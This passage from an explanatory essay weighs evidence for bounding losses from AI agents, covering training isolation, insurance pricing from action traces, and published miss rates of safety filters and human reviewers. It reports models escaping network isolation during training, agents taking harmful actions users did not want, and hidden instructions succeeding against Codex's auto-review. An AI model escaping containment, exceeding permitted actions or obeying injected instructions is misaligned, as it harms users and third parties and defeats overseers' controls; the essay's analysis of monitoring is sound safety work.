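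One of these protections is to train frontier models without live internet access, which works more like a loss cap than a filter because it limits what a harmful action can reach, as long as the isolation holds. The isolation failed in September, when a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured network service. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes. OpenAI also replayed the July attack on Hugging Face with the new monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems.

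These are times from an action to an alert, but a filter has to decide before the action. There are also only two cases, and even if both were random draws from all such incidents, detecting both would only support an upper limit of 78% on the share of incidents missed.

### Pricing insurance from action records

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose pricing insurance from an agent's record of actions, a method they call trace-economic underwriting. Software sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, paying or deleting, then multiplies the action's irreversibility by a weighted sum of its reach, its uncertainty, its timing and how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused a loss. A fully reversible action therefore scores zero. The score for a run is 60% the average score of all its actions and 40% the average score of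 the riskiest fifth. Another formula converts the run's score into a probability of loss.

The software then estimates the claimable loss, the part that the insurance contract would pay:

Expected claimable loss = probability of loss × attribution discount × insurer's share × average insured amount

The insured amount is the loss above the deductible, up to the policy limit. The attribution discount accounts for claims that would fail because the cause of the loss is unclear from the logs.

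Suppose the office agent's policy has a $50,000 deductible and a $250,000 limit, the company bears 10% of the insured amount, and the attribution discount is 0.8. A missed commitment that costs $1 million then leads to an average payment of $180,000. At 0.01 misses a month, the expected monthly loss is $10,000, of which $1,800 is claimable. The insurer could therefore price the policy correctly even though it covers less than a fifth of the expected loss.

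In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, an agent repairs code and then changes a live database without a trial run. The formulas give a 22.1% chance of loss and a stake of $29,200, so the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is $12,324, which is 105% of the expected loss, plus $50, plus 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The paper puts that average at about $18,327, which looks too low. If a failed job costs $29,200 on average and 22.1% of jobs fail, the worst 5% of cases must average at least $29,200, and the same formula would give a premium of about $15,600.

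### How well the pricing works

Xu and colleagues tested the pricing on 25,000 simulated runs. Charging every customer the same premium gave an average error of about $17,700 per run, and pricing from the action records reduced it to $569. But the simulator generated the recorded features from the true probability of failure plus noise, so the records were bound to help predict failure. On 5,000 real runs of coding agents, the risk score ranked a failed run above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

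They also applied the method to 1,000 real coding runs from the public SWE-smith collection. Intervening whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost of review reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, with interventions in 18.8% of runs. The dollar amounts came from the same scoring rules, not from observed losses, and the saving from each intervention was an assumed share of the expected loss. The 72% therefore compares policies under stated assumptions and does not measure how often a reviewer or filter would miss something.

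Experts checked the labels on 300 of these runs and accepted 295 unchanged. This agreement is weaker evidence than independent labeling would provide, because the second expert reviewed labels that were already filled in. The reviewers fully accepted the reasoning about loss in only 53.7% of runs and partly accepted it in the rest. Xu and colleagues say the audit supports the labels but not the size of the losses.

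The loss sizes come from 31 public events, ranging from an $812 dispute over an airline chatbot's advice to a $2.3 billion cyberattack on a payment network. The paper states that these are not insurance claims for AI agents and are "not used as frequency data". A list of known losses leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong, so it can't be used to calculate a loss rate per run. The paper also maps 10,037 public cyber incidents to its categories of loss. This mapping shows that the categories cover most kinds of incident, but not how often agents cause them.

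### Why a premium can rest on an estimate

An insurer can survive some wrong estimates. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies that run the hypothetical office agent and charges each $3,000 a month. It collects $3 million a month and expects to pay out $1.8 million, so average claims could be two-thirds higher than expected before they exceeded premiums. With about 120 missed commitments a year across all the companies, it would soon have enough data to correct its prices. The policy limit also caps what it pays on any claim.

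Estimated premiums still need a large margin. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, premiums with a 30% charge for tail losses covered claims and administrative costs in 23.8% of periods. Raising the charge to 100% increased that share to 79.8% without outside capital or reinsurance, but fewer customers would buy at that price. A shared flaw could exhaust any ordinary margin. If it caused one missed commitment at each of the 1,000 companies in the same month, the hypothetical insurer would owe about $180 million.

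A safety bound must be at least as high as the expected loss from the particular deployment, including losses to the company and to outsiders. An estimate that is as likely to be too low as too high doesn't meet this requirement, even if an insurer could profit from it because the errors average out. The estimate also doesn't apply to agents outside the insured role. Xu and colleagues restrict their method to agents with defined tasks and limited permissions, and consider an unrestricted general-purpose agent uninsurable.

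### Miss rates that developers publish

Both an insurer and the author of a safety case could start from published filter error rates. Anthropic has published several for Claude Code, each measured on a different set of harmful actions. It reported that the filter missed 17% of 52 real harmful actions and a smaller share of 1,000 generated attempts to send sensitive data outside, many of them disguised. In a later study, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent, and Anthropic replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. It then compared the testers' decisions with the filter's.

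| Test of the Claude Code filter | Harmful cases | Miss rate | 95% upper limit | Invented monthly bound at the measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% | 28% | $170,000 |
| Commands planted in testers' sessions | 1,053 | 11.0% | 12.7% | $110,000 |
| Generated attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% | 7.1% | $57,000 |

The bounds cover the office agent's outside commitments, and the upper limits assume independent cases. Anthropic doesn't say how many different planted commands it used, so those cases may not be independent. With the 81% rate that Ji and colleagues measured on ambiguous tasks, the bound would be $810,000. None of these tests included a price quote, so an operator has no good reason to choose one rate over another for commitments.

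The causes of the misses make it harder still to apply the rates elsewhere. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the judge treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history. The miss rate may therefore depend on how vague users' instructions are, and an instruction such as "settle the month's invoices" is also vague.

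The testers caught only 13.6% of the planted commands, and their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Requiring approval from both the tester and the filter would still have let through 110 of the 1,053 planted commands, compared with 116 for the filter alone. Anthropic nevertheless recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The advice may still be right, because a careful engineer with a few important decisions is in a different position from a paid tester who sees dozens of routine requests. But a safety case that relies on human review also needs a miss rate for those reviewers.

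Trajectory Labs tested OpenAI's auto-review filter in Codex in a study commissioned by Anthropic. Hidden instructions succeeded in 19.03% of 720 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and in 5.83% with auto-review on. The success rate with the filter was about 31% of the rate without it. This ratio is only roughly comparable to a miss rate, because the agent may have behaved differently with auto-review on. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of auto-review, which could change the results.

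The table shows what an operator would still have to establish before using each source in a bound on expected loss.

| Source | What it measures or calculates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Time needed to evade safeguards, converted into expected harm | Number of attempts, damage per success, fast-moving harm |
| Barrett and colleagues | Confidence needed in each part of an argument | The exposure rates, miss rates and loss caps themselves |
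| Xu and colleagues | Estimated claimable loss per run | Real frequency of harm, the filter's miss rate, uninsured losses |
| Anthropic | Misses by one filter and by human testers on planted commands | Exposure rate, cost of each miss, transfer to other kinds of work |
| Business Today | Time to an alert in one real incident and one replay | Miss rate, exposure rate, loss before anyone responds |
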